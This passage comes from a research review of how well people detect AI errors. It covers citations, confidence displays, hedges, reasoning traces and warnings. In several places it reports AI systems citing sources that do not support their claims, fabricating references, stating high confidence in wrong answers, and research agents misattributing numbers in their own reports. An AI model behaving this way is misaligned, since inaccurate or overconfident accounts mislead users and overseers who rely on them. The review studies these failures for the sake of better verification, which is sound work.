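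A small badge effect could still matter, because so few people click on citations. Suppose people catch 20% of errors without a source and 80% when they read one. The overall catch rate rises to 35% if a quarter of people read the source, but only to 20.6% if 1% do. In the 1% case, the badge effect would cancel the gain if it lowered everyone else's catch rate from 20% to 19.4%, a change too small for most experiments to detect. Getting more people to read the evidence therefore matters much more than adding citations. The simplest way is probably to put the source's key sentence next to the claim, so that people can read it without clicking.

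### When the citation doesn't support the claim

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had accurate sources to check against, but in practice citations are often poor. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran some of the prompts on newer models. They split answers that used web search into individual claims. AI judges checked whether web pages supported each claim, and agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

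Only 30% to 46% of all claims were supported by the citation right after them, depending on the chatbot and the setting. The rest weren't necessarily false, since another citation in the answer supported many of them, and a page the chatbot had found but not cited supported many others. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the chatbot had found, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

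A user who clicks on the nearest link and doesn't find the claim learns little, because this also happens with many true claims. She will reject many true claims if she rejects everything the nearest link doesn't support, but if she learns from experience to ignore failed checks, she will miss real errors.

Citations score higher on some other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives figures for deep research agents, which search many web pages and write a long report with references. On one set of research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. On another set, with stricter scoring of citation quality, the best system reached 65%. The 30% to 46% above is a share of all claims, including any without a citation, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

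Completely made-up sources are a smaller problem. Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of citations were fabricated, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were. The systems and questions differed, which may explain the gap. Fabricated sources are also the easiest to catch because their links lead nowhere, but readers will only notice this if they click.

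Real sources can mislead people in ways that are harder to notice. In a test described in Popular Science's *Study: Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*, the Overviews were right about nine times out of ten, but some of the wrong answers cited a reliable page and misstated its contents. A reader who opens the page can catch this. If the source contains the error, reading it makes things worse, as with the websites in Yazan and colleagues' study that wrongly credit elephants.

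A real number in the wrong place is an even harder case. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents, whose claims should match the results in the agents' own files. Of 53 numbers that the files didn't support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as another experiment or measure, and six didn't appear at all. After adjustment to represent all the claims in the papers, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. In some cases, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average, or the old method's score as the new method's.

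Someone who checks such a claim by searching the file for the number will find it and probably conclude the claim is right. To catch the mistake, she has to read what the number refers to. Two of the four errors in Law and colleagues' experiment worked the same way. One claim put email's share of traffic from visitors aged 45 to 70 at 45%, which was the figure for visitors of all ages. Without the red marking, a reader would have had to notice that the panel lacked a step selecting the age group.

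A highlighted figure or short snippet can therefore be worse than a slightly longer passage if it cuts off the row label or the sentence explaining what the figure measures. The same problem can arise with models trained to quote their evidence (see "Can models be trained to give answers that are cheap to check?"). An exact quotation shows that the words are in the source, but the reader still has to judge whether they support the claim.

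## Does stated confidence help?

Stated confidence can help people catch AI mistakes, but only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In an experiment where it usually was lower, red highlights on doubtful numbers roughly doubled the share of people who made the right decision. In a 2026 experiment with the kind of confidence signals that language models ordinarily produce, none of the three ways of displaying them made people more accurate.

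### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if its numbers match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. It discriminates if wrong answers get lower marks than right ones. A signal can have either property without the other. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and marks them in one of three ways:

| Marks | Answers at each mark | Calibration error | AUC |
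|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on everything | 80 right, 20 wrong | 0 points | 0.50 |
| 98% or 62% | At 98%: 49 right, 1 wrong. At 62%: 31 right, 19 wrong | 0 points | 0.78 |
| 99% or 97% | At 99%: 80 right. At 97%: 20 wrong | 20 points | 1.00 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the mark and the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{mark}_m - \text{share right}_m\right|$$

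Here n_m is the number of answers with a given mark and N is the total. AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher mark than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

If 80% of answers are correct, marking every answer 80% is perfectly calibrated. The user can judge how wary to be overall, but she has no reason to check one answer rather than another. Suppose again that a check costs $1.00, finds 70% of errors and saves $20 for each error found. With 80% on everything, each check is worth $2.80, so she checks all 100 answers, spends $100 and finds 14 errors. If half the answers are instead marked 98% and half 62%, also accurately, a check is worth $0.28 on the first kind and $5.32 on the second. She checks only the 50 answers marked 62%, spends $50 and finds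 about 13 errors.

The marks of 99% and 97% separate right from wrong perfectly, but few readers would take "97%" as a warning.

### Highlights in AI search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that used models from 2023 or earlier. In the first, 90 people in the United States imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine that returned links, and the others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

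The last choice always involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, so the 4Runner seemed to have less space than the other vehicle when it actually had more.

People with AI search took 1.6 minutes per choice, and people with the search engine took 3.4. Both groups did well on the first four choices (95% and 92% right). On the last one, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, but only 47% of those with AI search did.

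All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the AI tool chose the wrong vehicle, a catch rate of zero. The 24 who chose correctly had got accurate answers from the tool, many after putting the question in their own words or splitting it into several searches. Afterwards, people rated the AI tool's results as no less reliable than the search engine's.

In the second experiment, all 120 participants used AI search and made three choices. The tool ran on GPT-3, an older model, because it let the researchers see the probability of each word it wrote. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements highlighted in red if their probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A third saw only the red highlights.

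The groups did about equally well on the first two choices. On the third, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green highlights and 53% of those who saw only red highlights.

Most of this gain came from people searching again. Among those with highlights who began by asking for a full comparison, 5 of 24 (21%) followed up on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 (48%) followed up on the third, when it was wrong. Only 2 of 19 people with plain text followed up on either choice. The highlights therefore led people to check wrong answers more often, without making them much warier of right ones.

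The set-up favoured the highlights, though, because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the third choice. Red numbers therefore tended to be wrong, and anyone who searched again was likely to get the right ones. A real model may assign high probability to false numbers and produce them again when the search is repeated. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a reliable signal when a check takes one more search, but more than 40% of those who had highlights still chose the wrong vehicle.

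### Improbable words and wrong words

The probability of a word measures how predictable the wording was, not whether it is correct. A programmer can name a variable in dozens of ways, so any one name may be improbable without being a mistake.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to fix faulty AI-written code for three short problems, with 10 minutes for each. The code for one problem had no highlights. In another, highlights marked code to which the AI had given a low probability, and in the third, they marked code that programmers were likely to change. The researchers chose the highlights for the third by having other programmers fix the same code first and marking whatever at least four out of six had edited.

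In one problem, the code added a stray "0" to every result. The edit-based highlights marked only that "0", while the probability-based ones marked correct code such as "if" and "return".

Programmers passed 50% of the tests with edit-based highlights, 38% with no highlights and 30% with probability-based highlights, but these differences could be due to chance. They were clearly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, taking 8.6 minutes rather than 9.6. They left 35% of the code marked by edit-based highlights unchanged, compared with 54% of the same code when it wasn't highlighted. Probability-based highlights, which marked improbable code, barely affected what they changed.

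The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. They could also mislead people. Deleting the stray "0" made the code pass the tests but left another bug that appeared in a rare case. Three of the nine people who had these highlights on that problem submitted code with that bug. This was about the same share as without the highlights, but they finished sooner.

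*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more realistic signals on 192 people without medical jobs. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. They could also open links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw improbable words shaded red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty signal. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the catch and false alarm rates.

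| What people saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence signal | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| One score | 45% | 23% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| A score for each step | 48% | 18% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Shaded words | 43% | 11% | 1.02 | 0.69 |

None of the displays clearly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Shading words as a warning made people more willing to accept answers, perhaps because the unshaded words looked as if something had approved them. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers with or without highlights on the supporting facts. The highlights made checking faster, but they too made people more inclined to believe that an answer was right.

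People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people without a signal. Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a risk, because people may rely on the scores instead of checking facts. But people with step scores searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. They may have mostly skipped searches they didn't need, although this didn't make them more accurate.

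The results may be disappointing mainly because the confidence scores were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers whose scores were good guides to correctness, because they wanted to reflect how models behave in practice, and models are often overconfident when wrong.

### Hedges in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on its answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time when it began with "I would answer it's", which has no explicit marker of confidence. People seem to read a plain statement as a fairly confident one.

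Hedges have a weaker effect in front of a full answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, with links, and half of the answers were wrong. For one group, the researchers began a random half of the answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, they used an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

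| Answers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 44% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge | 52% | 11% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 33% | 5% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 48% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Hedging made people less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. It did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and impersonal hedges may have made them worse. This is expected, because the hedges were random and so carried no information about the answer. They could help people tell the difference only by prompting them to check, and people did search the web more often after first-person hedges (34% of questions, against 23%).

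Seeing some hedges may make people more careful in general. A group that never saw any caught 33% of wrong answers and rejected about 12% of right ones. The group that saw first-person hedges caught more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones, even when an answer had no hedge. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 64% for the group without hedges. But people who had no AI scored 74%, so the hedges only made up for the harm done by an AI that was wrong half the time.

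A hedge almost eliminated reliance in the trivia experiment but reduced it only modestly in the Copilot experiment, probably because the trivia task gave people little to go on except the opening phrase, while Copilot's answers also gave reasons and sources. An opening "I'm not sure" may have little effect once a reader has seen a fluent argument for "yes".

### The gap between model and reader confidence

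Most chatbots don't show users how probable the model's answer was. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that programmers therefore receive low-confidence code just as readily as high-confidence code. They have to infer the model's confidence from what it writes.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well models and readers could tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. They took the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini had assigned to their own answers, then showed people the answers with explanations and asked how likely each one was to be right. The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing (0.5). On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated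 the models' accuracy.

Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made readers more confident than short ones (a median of 24 to 34 words). But readers with long explanations were no better at spotting errors than readers who saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the sentence.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their own probabilities warrant. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The second is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

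Matching the wording to the probability narrowed the gap. In a second set of experiments, the researchers worded the explanations as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever the model's actual probability. When they looked only at cases where the wording happened to fit the probability, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right from wrong answers better. This only simulates a chatbot whose wording always fits, since nobody used one. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

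Better judgment of the chatbot didn't lead to better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those questions. People who are warned that an answer is doubtful still have to find the right one, which participants in the SUV experiment could do with another search.

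### Confident errors and needless hedges

A confidence signal fails most seriously when it shows high confidence in a wrong answer, because people may take that as a reason not to check. One of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

When researchers simply ask models for a confidence score, the models often report high confidence in wrong answers. On questions from the Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported high confidence in 130 of their 138 wrong answers, according to *Performance of the Large Language Models*. These models are now old, and they reported high confidence in nearly all their right answers too. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports a similar problem when models used heart tracings to identify heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Gemini's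 average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were lower, at 75.1% and 72.7%, but its scores were hardly better for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Stated confidence can be of some use even when its average is nearly the same for right and wrong answers. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a model predicted which patients would develop a complication after bleeding around the brain. Its confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. Predictions with confidence of 75 or more were wrong less often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still wrong.

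*Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether models' confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. In it, 20 leading models answered 452 two-option questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. For 15 models, these choices measurably tracked whether the answer was right. Four gave unclear results, and DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its right answers.

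When models instead gave scores from 0 to 100, the result depended on where the researchers drew the line between high and low confidence. Most models failed with the line at 50, because nearly all their answers scored far above it, but most passed with the line at 90 or 95. Much of the information therefore seems to be in differences near the top of the scale, such as the one between 99% and 97% in the example above. Readers are likely to miss these differences. A designer could test where a model's errors begin to increase and highlight answers that score below that point, instead of printing the raw score.

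Hedging too much also has a drawback. The table below applies the rates for impersonal hedges from Kim and colleagues' experiment to the 100 answers in the example, assuming people would react the same way.

| Answers with a hedge | Wrong answers caught (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| All 100 | 9.6 | 13.5 |
| Only the 50 marked 62% | 9.4 | 7.8 |

If the AI hedges every answer, people catch three more errors but reject about nine more right answers. If it hedges only the doubtful answers, they catch nearly as many errors and reject fewer than four more right ones. The trade-off gets worse as models improve. If only 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, hedging all 100 would lead people to catch about 1.5 more errors and reject about 10.5 more right answers. A hedge on every answer also works much like a fixed notice that AI can make mistakes (see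 "Do warnings, suggested checks and user training help?").

Companies have a commercial reason to let their models hedge too little. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none). Impersonal hedges didn't have this effect, but they did less to improve accuracy. In its summary of earlier research, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that models hedge little and inconsistently, though fine-tuning can bring their wording closer to their actual confidence (see "Can models be trained to give answers that are cheap to check?").

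## Does showing the reasoning help?

Seeing an AI's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes when they can check the steps themselves, but otherwise it mostly makes them more willing to accept the answer. In an experiment with exam problems chosen to be too hard for the participants, people caught 47% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and between 42% and 53% when they also saw some form of reasoning. Students checking short solutions to school maths problems did much better, and usually found the exact step that was wrong.

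### Explanations as a way to check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border. The highlighted routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes worked the same way (see "Why are mistakes missed, and when do people check at all?").

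An explanation can be accurate and still not let anyone check the answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to identify the nearest exit. A correct path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away, so the user would need to see the shortest path to each. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

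Many researchers have instead tried to make explanations faithful, meaning they show how the model actually reached its answer. Fok and Weld think this matters less for a single decision. An argument the model came up with afterwards can be good enough if every step is correct. A list of all the numbers inside the model would be faithful but useless for checking. Faithful explanations are more useful to developers who want to know why a model fails.

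Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments fits their argument. They list 29 tasks and ask whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed checking. The explanations did not clearly produce this result in any of the other 24. But Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, already knowing the results. An earlier paper they both co-wrote also lists one of the five successes, a quiz game, as a case where the AI would have done better alone.

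### Early experiments

That earlier paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), reports a test of whether explanations help people spot an AI's errors. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone, so that each could correct the other. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw reasons, given as highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

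The AI's help raised accuracy on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not clearly raise it further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's choice. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the averages changed little. On book reviews, these explanations made people slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

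Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often on those items, but their final accuracy didn't clearly improve.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations written by ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims for a game in which they tried to fool readers.

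| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People took 1.0 minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages, and their overall accuracy was about the same (74% and 73%). But ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly, so people would have done slightly better by always copying its answer. When it was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

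People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that supported the claim. Kim and colleagues later found that contradictions had a similar effect, and that explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong (see "Do citations and source passages help?").

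### Five groups and eight exam problems

The explanations in these early experiments were short, and most of them came from older systems. Current chatbots often show some version of their reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues compared these traces with other kinds of explanation in May 2026. Their participants had finished high school, and each judged eight answers to exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, half of them wrong. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of $3. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw the answers in a different form:

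- One group saw only the answers.
- Another also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had answered the problems. These traces can run to a page or more and include moments where the model questions its own work.
- A third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by another model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show users what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.
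- A fourth saw a one-sided explanation. A different DeepSeek model received the answer, right or wrong, with instructions to explain why it was correct.
- The last group saw a two-sided explanation, in which that same model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues reported accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted. The rates below follow from those figures.

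| What people saw with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 42% | 25% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Full reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Two-sided explanation | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

People who saw only the answer did barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Palod and colleagues had intended. One-sided explanations and full traces mainly led people to reject fewer right answers, and the catch rate fell slightly. Only the two-sided explanation raised the catch rate by more than a point or two.

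After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but 57% of the full traces, even though the one-sided explanations came from a model that hadn't produced the answers. When people found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their catch rate works out at about 16%. When they didn't, they accepted 36% of the answers and caught about 78% of the wrong ones.

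When people felt they had understood the reasoning, they missed most of the errors. That feeling may not have caused the misses. People rated the reasoning after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to call its reasoning helpful.

### Arguments for and against

People shown the full trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people shown the two-sided explanation (a d′ of 0.58, against 0.54), and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the two-sided explanation was the only one that genuinely improved this ability. People with the trace were more inclined to accept answers, so they missed more errors but rejected fewer right answers.

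People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw just the answer. Palod and colleagues describe it as the only form with this result, but the summary had it too, by a smaller margin.

The groups were also small. Each one judged fewer than about 100 wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by 14 points in catch rate by chance. The gap between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone was 6 points. If that is the true difference, an experiment would need roughly 240 people in each group to detect it reliably. Even the largest gap in d′, between the answer alone and the full trace, could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are worth studying further, but this experiment isn't enough evidence to prefer them yet.

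If the rates in the table are right, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how common and how harmful errors are. When half of the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, people are equally accurate with either one. If only 10 of 100 answers were wrong, people with two-sided explanations would catch about one more error than people with traces, but they would also reject seven or eight more right answers.

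Si and colleagues' results also suggest that two-sided explanations mostly change acceptance bias. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, participants who saw arguments on both sides judged 56% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for those who saw a one-sided explanation. When its verdict was correct, they judged 73% correctly, compared with 87%. These rates give nearly the same d′ for two-sided explanations (0.76) and one-sided ones (0.74), but a much lower acceptance bias for two-sided ones (0.23, compared with 0.76). The comparison is rough because each group had only 16 people and those who saw both sides got no overall verdict from ChatGPT.

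A likely reason is that a model can argue well for a false conclusion. One claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranked fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third. Both arguments sounded equally informed, so a reader who didn't know the answer could only compare how convincing they were. People most often said they decided this way.

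Arguments against a correct answer can also lack evidence. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The "reasons why this answer might be incorrect" were possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, with no evidence that the AI had made them. They give a reader grounds for general suspicion, but no reason to doubt this answer more than any other.

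Some of Si and colleagues' participants had an easier time because ChatGPT failed to argue for the false side and gave the same verdict twice. Participants mentioned this agreement in about 27% of their comments on how they decided. Newer models may be better at arguing for whatever they are told to, which would remove this clue. A different approach is to have a separate AI look for actual faults (see "Does a second AI help people judge the first?").

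### Missing steps and missing facts

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of error people notice in an AI's reasoning. The researchers showed 800 people one item each: a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was error-free. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or added a made-up detail. They made the verdict match the standard answer in half of the items and contradict it in the other half. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

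| Reasoning | Flagged overall | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers were better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning when the flaw was a contradiction (d′ of about 1.5) or a made-up detail (about 1.4) than when it was a missing step (about 0.75). Contradictions and made-up details are on the page, but to notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there. Readers may also fill the gap without noticing, or consider the step too obvious to mention. They may sometimes be right that it was too obvious, so some of the omissions they didn't flag may not have been real errors.

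This matters because omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine the reasoning of six models. AI checkers had trouble with them too. When asked a general question about errors, a checker found 31% of the missing steps. When the question listed the kinds of error to look for, the checker found 79%, with no increase in false alarms. A question focused on omissions raised that to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the clean reasoning. Park and colleagues didn't test whether a similar list would help people.

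The last two columns of the table suggest that many people judged the reasoning by its conclusion. They flagged clean reasoning much more often when it led to the wrong verdict, though such reasoning arguably does have a flaw somewhere. But they also flagged every type of planted error less often when the verdict was right, perhaps because readers who agree with an answer have less reason to look for faults in the argument.

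A confident tone also made people flag errors less often. Park and colleagues reworded the reasoning to sound either hedged, with phrases such as "might" and "possibly", or confident, with phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt". People flagged an error in 50.4% of items with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the AI barely changed. These rates seem to include reasoning without errors, since the rates for flawed reasoning alone would average about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms as well as more missed errors.

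Moral verdicts are an unusual test because people can reasonably disagree with the standard answers. The researchers chose them partly for this reason, as a worst case where readers can't easily look up who is right. People may be better at finding a missing step in a calculation.

Reasoning with no visible mistakes can also lead to a wrong answer because the AI lacks information that the reader has. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict which job candidates a company would hire. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw scores for education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered most. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this score, and the researchers told participants so.

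Participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's and could then change their own. In the second half, their final predictions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with reasoning about three times as elaborate. The personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with the longer version. Part of this difference may have come from the first half, where people who saw reasoning did slightly better and so had less room to improve.

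The effects are small, but they are clearer than those in Palod and colleagues' experiment because each group had about 250 people. Participants already had the fact they needed, and the AI's reasoning couldn't help them judge how much weight to give it. Seeing the reasoning still moved them towards the AI's answer.

### Steps that readers can check

Worked steps are most useful when they are short, each one can be checked separately, and the reader knows enough to check them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested a case that meets all three conditions. They gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school maths problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. Students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was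 wrong.

One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor that has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. A correct solution gives the sides as 60 and 120 inches, converts these to 5 and 10 feet, and multiplies to get 50 square feet. If a solution instead converted 60 inches to 6 feet, a student could catch the mistake from that line alone.

Students who saw the steps as ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time. They did better with three interactive versions, judging 80.6% to 85.6% of solutions correctly and identifying the wrong step 79.3% to 85.2% of the time. These versions put the question beside the solution, listed the numbers it gave and marked each quantity in its own colour. The best one drew the solution as a diagram, with lines linking each number to the numbers it came from. Students weren't clearly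 faster with any of them. Zhou and colleagues changed several features at once, so it isn't known which ones helped.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. Naming the faulty step by luck is harder, so those results are better evidence that students found the errors. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones. No group saw just the answer, so the experiment shows that the layout of the steps matters but not how much the steps themselves help.

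Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also saw steps, but many couldn't check them. One trace used a rule for simplifying integrals whose limits are symmetric about zero, and only someone who knows calculus can confirm that the rule applies. The results also varied with how well people thought they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't solve it, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 57% with a summary or a two-sided explanation, and 59% with the full trace. When they said they already knew the solution, they judged 80% correctly with the answer alone, and no form of reasoning improved on that. These subgroups are even smaller than the main groups, so the exact figures are unreliable.

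Reasoning traces can also be too long to check. Zhou and colleagues' students took about 65 seconds to check a plain solution, or roughly 12 seconds per step. At that pace, a 100-step trace would take 20 minutes, and most people would give up long before the end. A summary is quicker to read because it leaves steps out, but missing steps are the errors that Park and colleagues' participants were worst at noticing. It may be better to train models to write short arguments that include every necessary step (see "Can models be trained to give answers that are cheap to check?").

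## Do warnings, suggested checks and user training help?

General warnings do little by themselves, but pointing people to a specific check seems to help. In one experiment, a warning icon alone did not lower people's trust in a chatbot that gave false health advice. In another, people kept out 44% of an AI's false edits when they had warnings and suggested searches, compared with 23% without either.

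A likely reason is that a disclaimer can only remind people that an answer might be wrong. A suggested check can also make the error easier to find, so checking is more often worth the effort (see "Why are mistakes missed, and when do people check at all?").

### Disclaimers and warning icons

Disclaimers require the least effort from users, who only have to read them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one on 400 people in the United States. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law school entrance exam and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw GPT-4o advice that was randomly right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group had to work out which answer the advice supported, because the text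 never stated it. A third group saw improbable words shaded red, as in some of the experiments in "Does stated confidence help?".

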